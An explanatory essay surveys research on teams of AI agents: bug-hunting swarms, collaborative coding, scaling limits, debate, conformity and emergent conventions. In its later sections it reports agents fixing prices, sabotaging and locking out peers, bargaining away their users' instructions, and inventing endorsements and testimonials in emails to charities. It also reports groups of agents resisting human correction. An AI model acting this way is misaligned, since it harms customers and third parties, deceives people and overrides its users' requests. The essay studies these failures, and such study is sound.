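Some work, such as searching software for security flaws, is easy to divide because one agent can still find a flaw when another misses a different one. In August 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own simulated computer and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

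Anthropic compared this swarm with agents that didn't communicate, each assigned to a particular part of the code. All the agents in this comparison ran on Claude Mythos Preview:

| | Communicating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 100,000 | 310,000 |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents and used about four times as many tokens. But the separate agents were told to search only each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Dividing all the tokens the swarm used by the number of flaws it found in the core directories gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in those directories.

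Most of the swarm's lead therefore came from searching longer and over a wider area. The forum may have helped agents choose where to look, since they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To measure the forum's effect, Anthropic would need a third group of agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

The swarm missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite its larger budget. Together, the two methods found 275 flaws, with only 12 found by both. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

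### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. In such a game, one agent's combat system has to work with another's map and a third's list of weapons. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the main program once somebody merges it.

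Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the changes. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged. The share they merged fell steeply as swarm size increased.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other. Anthropic measured how much of each file an agent worked on had been written by others, and gave more weight to the files that were mostly the agent's own. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% and 90% of these files, so its score is:

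(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A score near 0 means the agent worked almost alone. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept to its own files, so there was little to disagree about. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared a lot of code and merged most of their changes.

None of the games were good, even those made by Sonnet 5, which cooperated better. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, their controls were confusing, and they were very hard to learn. A merge shows that a change fitted into the program and that the swarm accepted it, but it doesn't show whether people would enjoy the game.

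Anthropic also tried assigning the agents to specialised teams and making one agent chief executive. Neither made much difference, although role descriptions had mattered a great deal in ChatDev. Newer models may need less guidance on how to play a role, or roles may do little for a project whose main problem is poor taste.

### Work that can and cannot be divided

Computer scientists have long studied how much faster a job becomes when several machines share it. If a fraction *p* of the job can be divided and the rest must happen in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the speedup from *n* machines:

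1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether the law also applies to agents. Teams of up to five wrote a library of mathematical functions, a data analysis or the code for an image. Each job had 20 parts, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another:

| Parts that can be done separately | Predicted speedup, five agents | Predicted speedup, unlimited agents |
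|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 10 of 20 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 4 of 20 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Teams gained most on the first kind of job and almost nothing on the last, as the law predicts. The law isn't a strict limit here, though, because it assumes that no other work happens during the sequential part. If ten equal parts form a chain and ten are independent, one agent can work through the chain while four others do the rest. The five agents finish in half the time one agent would need, a speedup of 2 rather than the law's 1.7.

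Teams did much worse when they had to divide the work themselves. With parts assigned in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Teams that chose their own parts were slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. They also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, or started on a part before the code it depended on existed.

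The disadvantage of assigning the parts in advance was that no other agent could take over a slow agent's work. The team typically waited 2.6 seconds for its slowest member, instead of 1.4.

The comparison favors teams with a leader because the researchers assigned the parts themselves and already knew which ones depended on others. In a real project, an orchestrator would have to work this out from the user's request, which takes tokens and may go wrong.

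Extra agents also cost money, even when they save little time. On the most sequential jobs, teams whose agents were assigned parts of the work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Costs grow partly because of communication, since the number of pairs of agents that might need to talk rises from 10 in a team of five to 3,160 in a team of 80.

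Frederick Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar limit in teams of agents that develop web applications, and finds that teams of about eight use the fewest tokens per agent. Eight may still not be the best team size, because a larger team can use fewer tokens per agent but more in total. For example, if one agent needs 150,000 tokens and eight need 100,000 each, the team of eight uses more than five times as many tokens overall.

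Even two agents can interfere with each other's work. In *CooperBench* (2026), each of two agents adds a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but both require changes to the same or closely connected code. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Diyi Yang, the senior author, concludes in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the bottleneck is "social intelligence – not coding skill". However, the single agent had both features in one context and never had to find out what a partner was planning, an advantage it would keep even if paired agents communicated well.

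### Gains in finance and losses in planning

Speed matters less if the result is wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the success rates of single agents and teams on six kinds of task. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents as many steps in total as a whole team. The table shows average success rates for four of the tasks, in per cent:

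| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Repairing real software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Teams with an orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent in finance and 50% worse in Minecraft. The transcripts suggest that teams helped when the work could be split into useful parts. To analyse a company, one agent could read news and regulations, another could read its official filings, and a third could study its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third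 agent did any necessary work.

Dividing the budget made this worse, because each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. Some of the teams' gain in finance, however, may come from extra computing. Kim and colleagues equalised the number of steps, but they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents.

On software repair, the best team arrangement, which combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents, did only slightly worse than a single agent. Each of eight models attempted only 20 problems, so the gap was about two successes out of 160. Agents that worked separately and had their outputs joined without checking did clearly worse, with a success rate of 44.4%.

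The researchers propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The financial, software and Minecraft results fit this rule. Office work doesn't, because a team of equals improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet a team with an orchestrator did worse, at 27.8%. The 45% threshold also depends on an estimated effect of team size that could be zero or negative.

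*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports that the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tasks. The researchers call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Minecraft and financial analysis scored almost the same on their complexity scale, so whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than its complexity.

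Another of their figures is easy to misread. They estimate that errors are "amplified" 17.2 times when agents work separately and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checks them. This estimate comes from the extra work visible in the transcripts and doesn't mean that teams failed 17 times as often. Across all the tasks, separate agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%:

63.0 ÷ 53.4 = 1.18

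### A reviewer's approval and a passed test

A reviewing agent reads code and predicts whether it will work, while a test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. The programmer's explanation can influence a reviewer but not the result of a test. A failed test also makes it easy to show the rest of the team a fault.

Suppose that 30% of a team's programs are faulty, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. The share of approved programs that are faulty is:

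(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.22

Approval has lowered the share only from 30% to 22%. A second reviewer on the same model may make the same choices, in which case its approval adds nothing. If every sound program passes a set of tests and only 20% of faulty ones do, the share of faulty programs among those that pass is much lower:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.08

The advantage depends on what the tests cover. The planner of the booking page forgot about time zones, so a test that the engineer writes from the planner's specification might book an appointment for 14:00 and check that the page shows 14:00. The page would pass, and a customer in another country would still arrive at the wrong time. A test that the user supplies, or that an agent writes from the original request without seeing the specification, is more likely to catch the mistake.

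A team can also decide in advance what a finished program must do. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) proposes a system in which agents declare the acceptance criteria before work starts, and a critic can veto any output that doesn't meet them. This makes it harder for a team to lower its standards in order to finish. But a veto helps only if the critic notices the fault, and the chess program's reviewers would have had no reason to use one. The criterion "the program refuses illegal moves" would have helped more, especially as an automated test.

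Some requirements are hard to turn into tests. A test could have checked whether Anthropic's fantasy games ran too fast for people to read, but not easily whether they were fun or had sensible controls. The agents would have needed people to play the games to find that out. Anthropic concludes that models still need "significant human direction" in this kind of work.

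## Agreement on opinions and conventions

Researchers can't measure whether discussion makes agents more accurate on questions of opinion, such as whether a country should join a military alliance, because no test can show which answer is right. They can still measure whether the agents change their answers and which answers they end up with.

### Friendly and hostile committees

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), Qian had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. One was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl, with four options from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". Some committees used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

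Each agent first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. The agents then replied to each other for four or five turns. With every reply, an agent also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose, and its current position. The other agents saw only the reply. Before each turn, the software gave the agent either a friendly instruction to look for common ground and concede good points, a hostile instruction to attack every position and not agree without a real reason, or no instruction.

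Qian measured the effect of the discussion in five ways. The ranges cover the different committees:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement the agent reported | Strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones |
| Agreement in the reply's text, judged by a model from another company | Matched the agent's own report in 81.8% to 92.2% of replies |
| Change of option at a single turn (committees of two) | 4.1% to 5.2% of turns |
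| Change in the probability of the option the agent already held (Qwen and Inkling) | Up 3.4 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Inkling |
| Option at the agent's last turn compared with its first choice | The same in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases |

Tone had a large effect on what the agents wrote, but it can't have had a similar effect on their positions, because they rarely changed position under any tone. Each tone applied to about a third of the turns, so even if every change of option had happened under one tone, agents would have switched on only about 16% of that tone's turns.

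### Why an agreeable transcript can mislead

The agents reported whether they agreed with a peer's message, which is different from changing their own answer. In one debate about university education, Inkling and Terra both began by choosing "completely disagree". Terra, under a hostile instruction, reported strong agreement with Inkling but objected that some people are better off with other kinds of training, and that calling university a fundamental right goes too far. Inkling accepted both corrections, reported that it leaned towards agreement, and kept its original answer. The transcript contains objections, concessions and agreement, even though the two agents had given the same answer before the discussion began.

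Agents can also accept an objection without changing their option. In 20 of the sampled turns from the mixed committees, an agent reported strong agreement with a peer that had mostly disagreed with it. The agent switched options in 11 of these turns and kept its option in the other nine. In the committees running on GPT-5.6 models alone, agents always switched in this situation. This is limited evidence that agreement leads agents to switch, because each agent wrote its reply and its new choice together, and the prompt required them to be consistent.

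An agent can switch options without changing its opinion much. In one of the 11 switches, a survey question asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra first chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that a sexual orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that people usually take the question to ask whether gay relationships are legitimate, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra now read the question differently, but its view of gay relationships was much the same.

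The probabilities suggest that agents kept their answers partly because they had already stated them. Before Qwen stated an answer, it gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 45.9%. Once its own answer was part of the text it was reading, the average was 93.0%. Qian attributes this jump to the agent having stated an answer, not to the debate. Objections did slightly weaken Qwen's support for its own reasoning. When asked to rate its earlier position, it usually moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" after a peer objected, but not after neutral text of similar length. Inkling's rating rarely changed.

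Stronger opposition only slightly increased how often agents changed their options. In a further experiment, Qian secretly instructed one agent to argue against its peer's conclusion. The peer then reported disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% without the instruction, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

These agents were far more stable than the GPT-4o agents that changed 37% of their answers to disputed exam questions when simply asked to reconsider. The type of question may explain part of the difference, since an agent can find a mistake by rereading its arithmetic, but an opinion may not contain one. But Qian's models were also newer, the agents probably agreed on many of the questions from the start, and the prompt told them not to change position just because they had to report it again. A fair comparison would give the same models factual and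 opinion questions under the same instructions.

Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, because agents that have all read the same prompt can seldom tell each other anything new. The study doesn't test this suggestion.

### Numbers that drift to the average

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 agents to agree on a number when there was no correct answer. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 100. In each round, it read the others' numbers, wrote a short reason and chose a new number. The prompt didn't suggest a method for reaching agreement.

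Most agents moved to the average. Three agents that start at 10, 40 and 100 can all move to 50 and finish in one round. Some agents left their own number out of the calculation, which gives:

(40 + 100) ÷ 2 = 70

(10 + 100) ÷ 2 = 55

(10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25

The average is still 50, and each agent is half as far from it as before, so the group still converges. But with only two agents, the average of the others is the other agent's number, so the two would swap numbers forever. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when both agents were very willing to adopt the other's number, though groups of ten such agents usually settled.

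Agents told to be stubborn drew the others towards their positions, and several stubborn agents could split a group into two camps. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were moving to 81. It moved towards 81 itself, and the others gradually followed.

In 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers, and larger groups gave more consistent results. Chen's group take this as a sign that adding agents can reduce a model's errors. But averaging, like voting, can't remove an error that all the agents share.

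Averaging was reasonable here because no number was better than another. The same readiness to compromise made teams less accurate when they ranked survival items with an expert, because that task had better and worse answers.

### How a population settles on a name

A convention is a choice that works only because everyone makes the same one, such as a team writing the day before the month in dates. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents can develop a convention with nobody in charge.

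In most of their experiments, 24 agents played a game in randomly chosen pairs. Both agents picked a name from the same ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games but didn't know it belonged to a larger population. Matches were rare at first, but one letter became more common, and soon every agent used it. Three of the four models reached this consensus within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus.

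All the letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often. Instead, each model's populations favoured particular letters, even where single agents had shown no preference. To find out why, Ashery's group followed agents on Llama 3.1 70B through their first three games with only two letters, Q and M:

- In the first game, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference.
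- In the second, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. The two letters remained about level.
- In the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories.

The bias came mainly from agents that had failed to match their partners twice. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partner played the other letter each time, returned to M 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. A small lead for M then made M more likely to match, which increased the lead.

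Evaluators can detect this bias without a whole population by giving a single agent an invented history of games. They would miss the bias if they asked only for the agent's first choice.

Once a population had settled on a convention, agents that always played the other letter could sometimes overturn it. The share of such agents required depended on the model and on which letter the population favoured. It was 2% in one case with Llama 3 70B, or a single agent in a population of 48, and 67% in one case with Llama 2.

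Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with pairs of meaningful words. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without calling the model each time. Interaction could create, strengthen or reverse a preference. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but populations settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

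Once populations were large enough, every one that reached consensus settled on the same word. The size required was two agents in one case and around 10,000 in another, so a trial with a few dozen agents may not show what a larger deployment will do. The choices aren't evidence of the agents' views on gender or sexuality, because the agents were only trying to match a partner's word.

### A thousand agents and two letters

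Ashery's agents had a memory and earned points for matching. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) removed both. Half the agents started with one letter and half with the other. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The prompt called the others "friends" but didn't mention agreement or a majority.

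Most of the ten models tended to pick the more popular letter. De Marzo and colleagues describe this tendency with a single number, the majority force *β*. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting letter A minus the share supporting letter B. The probability that the next agent picks A is then approximately:

*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(*βm*))

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Suppose 60% of a group supports A, so *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent picks A 55% of the time, and A's lead tends to shrink. With a force of 3, it picks A 77% of the time, and the lead tends to grow. With a force of 1, it picks A about 60% of the time, which is A's current share, so the lead tends to stay the same, much like the expected belief in the martingale model of debate. A majority can therefore form and last only if the force is above 1. The same equation describes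 how atoms in a magnet line up.

Full agreement takes a stronger force, and the force required rises with the size of the group. Even when everyone else supports A, an agent picks B with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). If the force is 2, that is roughly 2%, which means about one stray agent in a group of 50 but 18 in a group of 1,000. The expected number of strays falls below one when:

*β* > ½ ln *N*

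Here *N* is the number of agents, and the threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo's group derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. In most models the majority force also weakened as the list grew longer. Each model therefore has a critical group size, above which the agents would take impractically long to all agree. The estimates are about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested.

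The upper estimates rest on few runs, with only one for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents. The researchers compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 people in typical informal human groups. But people in such groups have to maintain relationships, while each agent was given an up-to-date list of every agent's choice. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as calling the result "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, not evidence that agents can work together on complex tasks.

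The simple formula also depends on the options being meaningless. When the options were "yes" and "no", models strongly preferred "yes" and the curve no longer fitted. Following the majority does no harm when the choice is between two letters, but two follow-up studies suggest it can lead models to wrong answers and unsafe values, according to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026).

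### Replaying human discussions

Some researchers use groups of agents to predict how groups of people would behave. For this purpose, the agents should agree as often as people do, and on the same kinds of answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested whether they do, using a classic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must pick the cards that could prove the rule false. The right answer is E and 7, but most people choose something else.

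Shao took 100 recorded discussions among people and created an agent for each participant. Shao gave each agent its participant's answer from before the discussion and instructed it to reason from that answer and defend it. All the agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message. The human consensus rate is 24% if their last recorded answers count and 57% if they don't. Because the agents almost never stayed silent, Shao also compared people and agents on the 45 groups in which every person had posted. People reached consensus in 51.1% of these groups, chat agents in 85.2% and reasoning agents in 95.6%. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a comparison based on the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps. The agents' higher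 rate was also not due to the software stopping discussions once they agreed, since consensus was just as common when every discussion ran to a fixed length.

To check whether the agents were recalling a famous puzzle, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", keeping the logic the same. The table gives percentages of all 100 groups, with silent people's last answers included:

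| Group | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Chat agents | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| Reasoning agents | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B agents | 23.7 | 42.0 |
| Chat agents, new words | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning agents, new words | 24.7 | 74.0 |

The reasoning agents agreed about equally often on both versions, but 88% of their unanimous answers were right on the original puzzle and only 25% with the new words. This drop in accuracy couldn't be detected from how often they agreed. The new wording made the rule less natural, so the drop doesn't prove that the agents had memorised the original answer.

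Discussion produced much of the agreement among chat agents but little of it among reasoning agents. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, the share of chat groups ending with identical answers fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, and the share agreeing on a wrong answer fell from 32.0% to 4.7%. Reasoning agents agreed in 91.0% of groups without seeing each other's messages, always on the right answer. With messages, they agreed in all groups, but 11.7% were wrong. Shao ran this control only on the original puzzle, so it's unclear whether the reasoning agents' wrong answers with the new words spread through discussion or came from each agent making the same mistake alone.

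On a question of opinion, the agents erred in the opposite direction, by converging too little. Shao used agents to replay a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, in which students who had looked for jobs began with different views from those who hadn't. Discussion closed most of the gap between the two groups of students. It closed the gap between the agents only about a third as much, or two thirds as much when the software kept reminding them of their starting opinions. With 20 students and one run of each version, this difference may be due to chance, but Qian's committees also kept most of their opinions.

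## When agents agree on a goal

Unlike a choice between two letters, a shared goal usually affects people outside the group, so agreement among the agents is only one of three standards for judging it. The other two are whether the goal matches what each agent's user asked for and whether it benefits third parties, who gave no instructions but are affected by the result. A goal can meet one of these standards and fail the other two.

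### Sellers that stop competing

In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10, and its goal was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

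Suppose four sellers share the customers equally. Competition has pushed the price down to 11, and the sellers then agree on a floor of 15:

| | Price of 11 | Price of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 100 | 80 |
| Profit on each sale | 1 | 5 |
| Profit of each seller | 25 | 100 |
| Profit of all four sellers | 100 | 400 |

The sellers gain 300 between them. The 80 remaining customers each pay 4 more, which costs them 320. The other 20 go without the product. If it was worth 13 to them on average, they lose an average benefit of 2 each, or 40 in total. Customers therefore lose 360, which is 60 more than the sellers gain.

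A seller can still profit from breaking the agreement. If it charges 14 and sells to 85 customers, it makes 340 in that round instead of 100. But if the others respond by returning to a price of 11, it makes 75 less in every later round, and after four of those rounds it is worse off overall. The threat of this response works only if the sellers can see each other's prices, but they don't need to exchange messages.

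This may explain what happened when Anthropic removed all direct communication between the agents. They matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price, close to 10. Proving collusion would require showing that the matched price stayed well above cost, and Anthropic gives no price levels for this version.

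The price floors met the agents' goal and, taken literally, their users' goal of profit, but customers paid higher prices. The users might object too, because price-fixing is illegal in many countries and an owner who asks for more profit doesn't usually mean to risk prosecution.

Other models behave in similar ways. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, in which every model tested used a message channel to negotiate and enforce price floors. But agents sometimes miss the arrangement that suits them best. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if nobody betrays than if everyone does. Although the agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their own rewards.

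Training also affects how readily agents collude. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a simulated contest between vending businesses in which Claude models lied and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. It left both out when training Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

### Three users and one program

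The sellers could all reach their goals at once, at the customers' expense. In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents goals they couldn't all reach. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

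With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one agent gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop, and some never ended.

Episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview reached a settlement, usually within two hours.

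The 98% describes only how the conflicts ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent took control by force and later gave it up for a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action faster. The agents in each episode also ran on the same model, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 agents would reach a truce with agents from another company.

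A truce can't give all three users what they requested, because the program can't be entirely in three languages. It may not give it to any of them:

| How the episode ends | Users who can get their language | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One agent locks the others out | One | The agent that wins |
| All but one agent give up | One | The agent that persists |
| The agents stop and ask for a person | None yet | People |
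| The agents hold a contest and accept the result | One | The agents |
| The conflict continues | None for certain | Nobody |

A lockout satisfies more users than a truce in which everyone stops. But following an instruction faithfully involves more than following its literal wording. Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks an agent to buy new shoes without stating the size or budget. Similarly, a user who asks for a program in Rust probably doesn't want the agent to sabotage colleagues or leave the program unusable for the people who depend on it.

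In many of the truces, the agents removed the harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. None of the three users has the program they requested, but they can all learn about the conflict, which only they can resolve. The people who use the program also benefit, because the agents stop changing it.

Other truces served the users less well. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and to keep the winner. The Rust agent expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping", or picking a measure for the result it would give. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions without protest. The test looked fair and all the agents agreed to it, but they had no permission to bargain away those instructions. Speed may have had nothing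 to do with why the users wanted Go or TypeScript. If the TypeScript user's staff know no other language, for example, they can't maintain the Rust program.

Agents that cooperated more readily would have sabotaged each other less, but they might also have fixed prices more easily. Anderson describes this as a trade-off in training between agents that defer to a group, which are more likely to collude, and agents that hold firmly to their own goals, which are more likely to fight. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations organised collective work that nobody had authorised.

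Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when each agent in it does. The contest over languages suggests one way this could happen. A user who told the losing agent to start again would be asking it to break an agreement with two other agents, which have their own users.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

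Anthropic designed its conflicts in advance, whereas agents in the AI Village pursue open-ended goals on the real internet and the organisers watch what happens. Each agent has its own computer, a memory file and access to a group chat. AI Digest has run the project since April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

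In October 2025, the organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page for checking which welfare benefits people could claim in six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on Reddit, but the site blocked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then called for an immediate switch to emailing charities, and the others followed. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) mentions no objection. By the end of that day, the agents had contacted more than 50 organisations.

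Only one charity gave a real answer. Two representatives of Heifer International wrote back separately, and both declined. Tekofsky (2025), in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, traces what the agents made of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof". The other Claude agents repeated the claim in their emails and enlarged it:

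| What agents wrote to charities | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Heifer had tested how fast the page loaded | Another agent, o3, had tested it |
| Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally | Heifer had declined it twice |
| Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people | The campaign had reached no users |

Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself and understood it correctly. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, but it relied on the claim when writing its emails.

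The agents agreed on a plan and carried it out energetically, but poor people gained nothing. Charities received false statements about another charity. The damage was small mainly because the agents had also made up most of the email addresses. Over two weeks, they tried to send about 300 emails for this project and a later one, but only a few dozen reached anybody. The organisers have since told them not to send unsolicited emails.

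One agent's mistake spread to the rest of the group, but the later project suggests that the agents' own tendency to exaggerate also contributed. In that project the agents were promoting a word puzzle, and nobody had started a false rumour about it, yet most of the Claude agents began to invent evidence after five or ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials. Sonnet 4.5's message in the earlier project may therefore only have given the agents a common story to exaggerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had called for the email campaign, sent seven emails, all of them truthful.

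### A near-consensus with one supporter

In May 2026, the organisers asked four agents to create their own leader by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on chosen examples. GPT-5.5 described the leader as a manager that would hand out work. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed starting from a very small model because it would be quick to train. It also wrote ten example situations for the leader, one of which showed how to avoid forcing a consensus.

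AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes how Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger model that would perform better. Opus 4.7 ignored this, assumed that GPT-5.5, which had said nothing, agreed, and told Kimi K2.6 that the group had nearly reached consensus. At that point, one agent supported the plan, one preferred another, and two had not given an opinion. Kimi then accepted the plan. If it did so because it believed the others already had, its support is weak evidence that the plan was good.

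After training a series of versions, the agents voted unanimously but reluctantly for the tenth, which they knew had a fault. It failed as soon as the organisers put it to work, because it could post in the chat but couldn't use its other tools. The organisers told the group to switch to the most capable model available, Kimi K2.6. Gemini had identified the right problem when it objected, but nobody knows whether its larger model would have been large enough.

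The agents approved the new leader unanimously as well. It directed them for 20 hours over five days while they built a dashboard of activity in the Village. The dashboard worked but listed one of the human organisers as a model. The agents could have voted the leader out at any time, but they praised it to the end, even though it hurried them with orders in capital letters. AI Village suggests that their tendency to seek consensus kept them from replacing it, but a standing instruction never to pause had also left them little time to consider doing so.

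### What a field project can show

The Village's records can show that a failure happened and the order of events, including who proposed a plan and whose objection the others ignored. But the organisers run each goal once and without control groups, so the records can't show how often such failures happen or whether an agent working alone would have done better.

Agents in the Village have repeatedly approved broken work, under different goals and with different models, which is stronger evidence than a single episode. During the poverty project, they spent a day checking a web page, and an organiser then found it was still faulty. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes a group whose text game needed four rounds of repairs because agents kept approving it before the next agent found serious faults.

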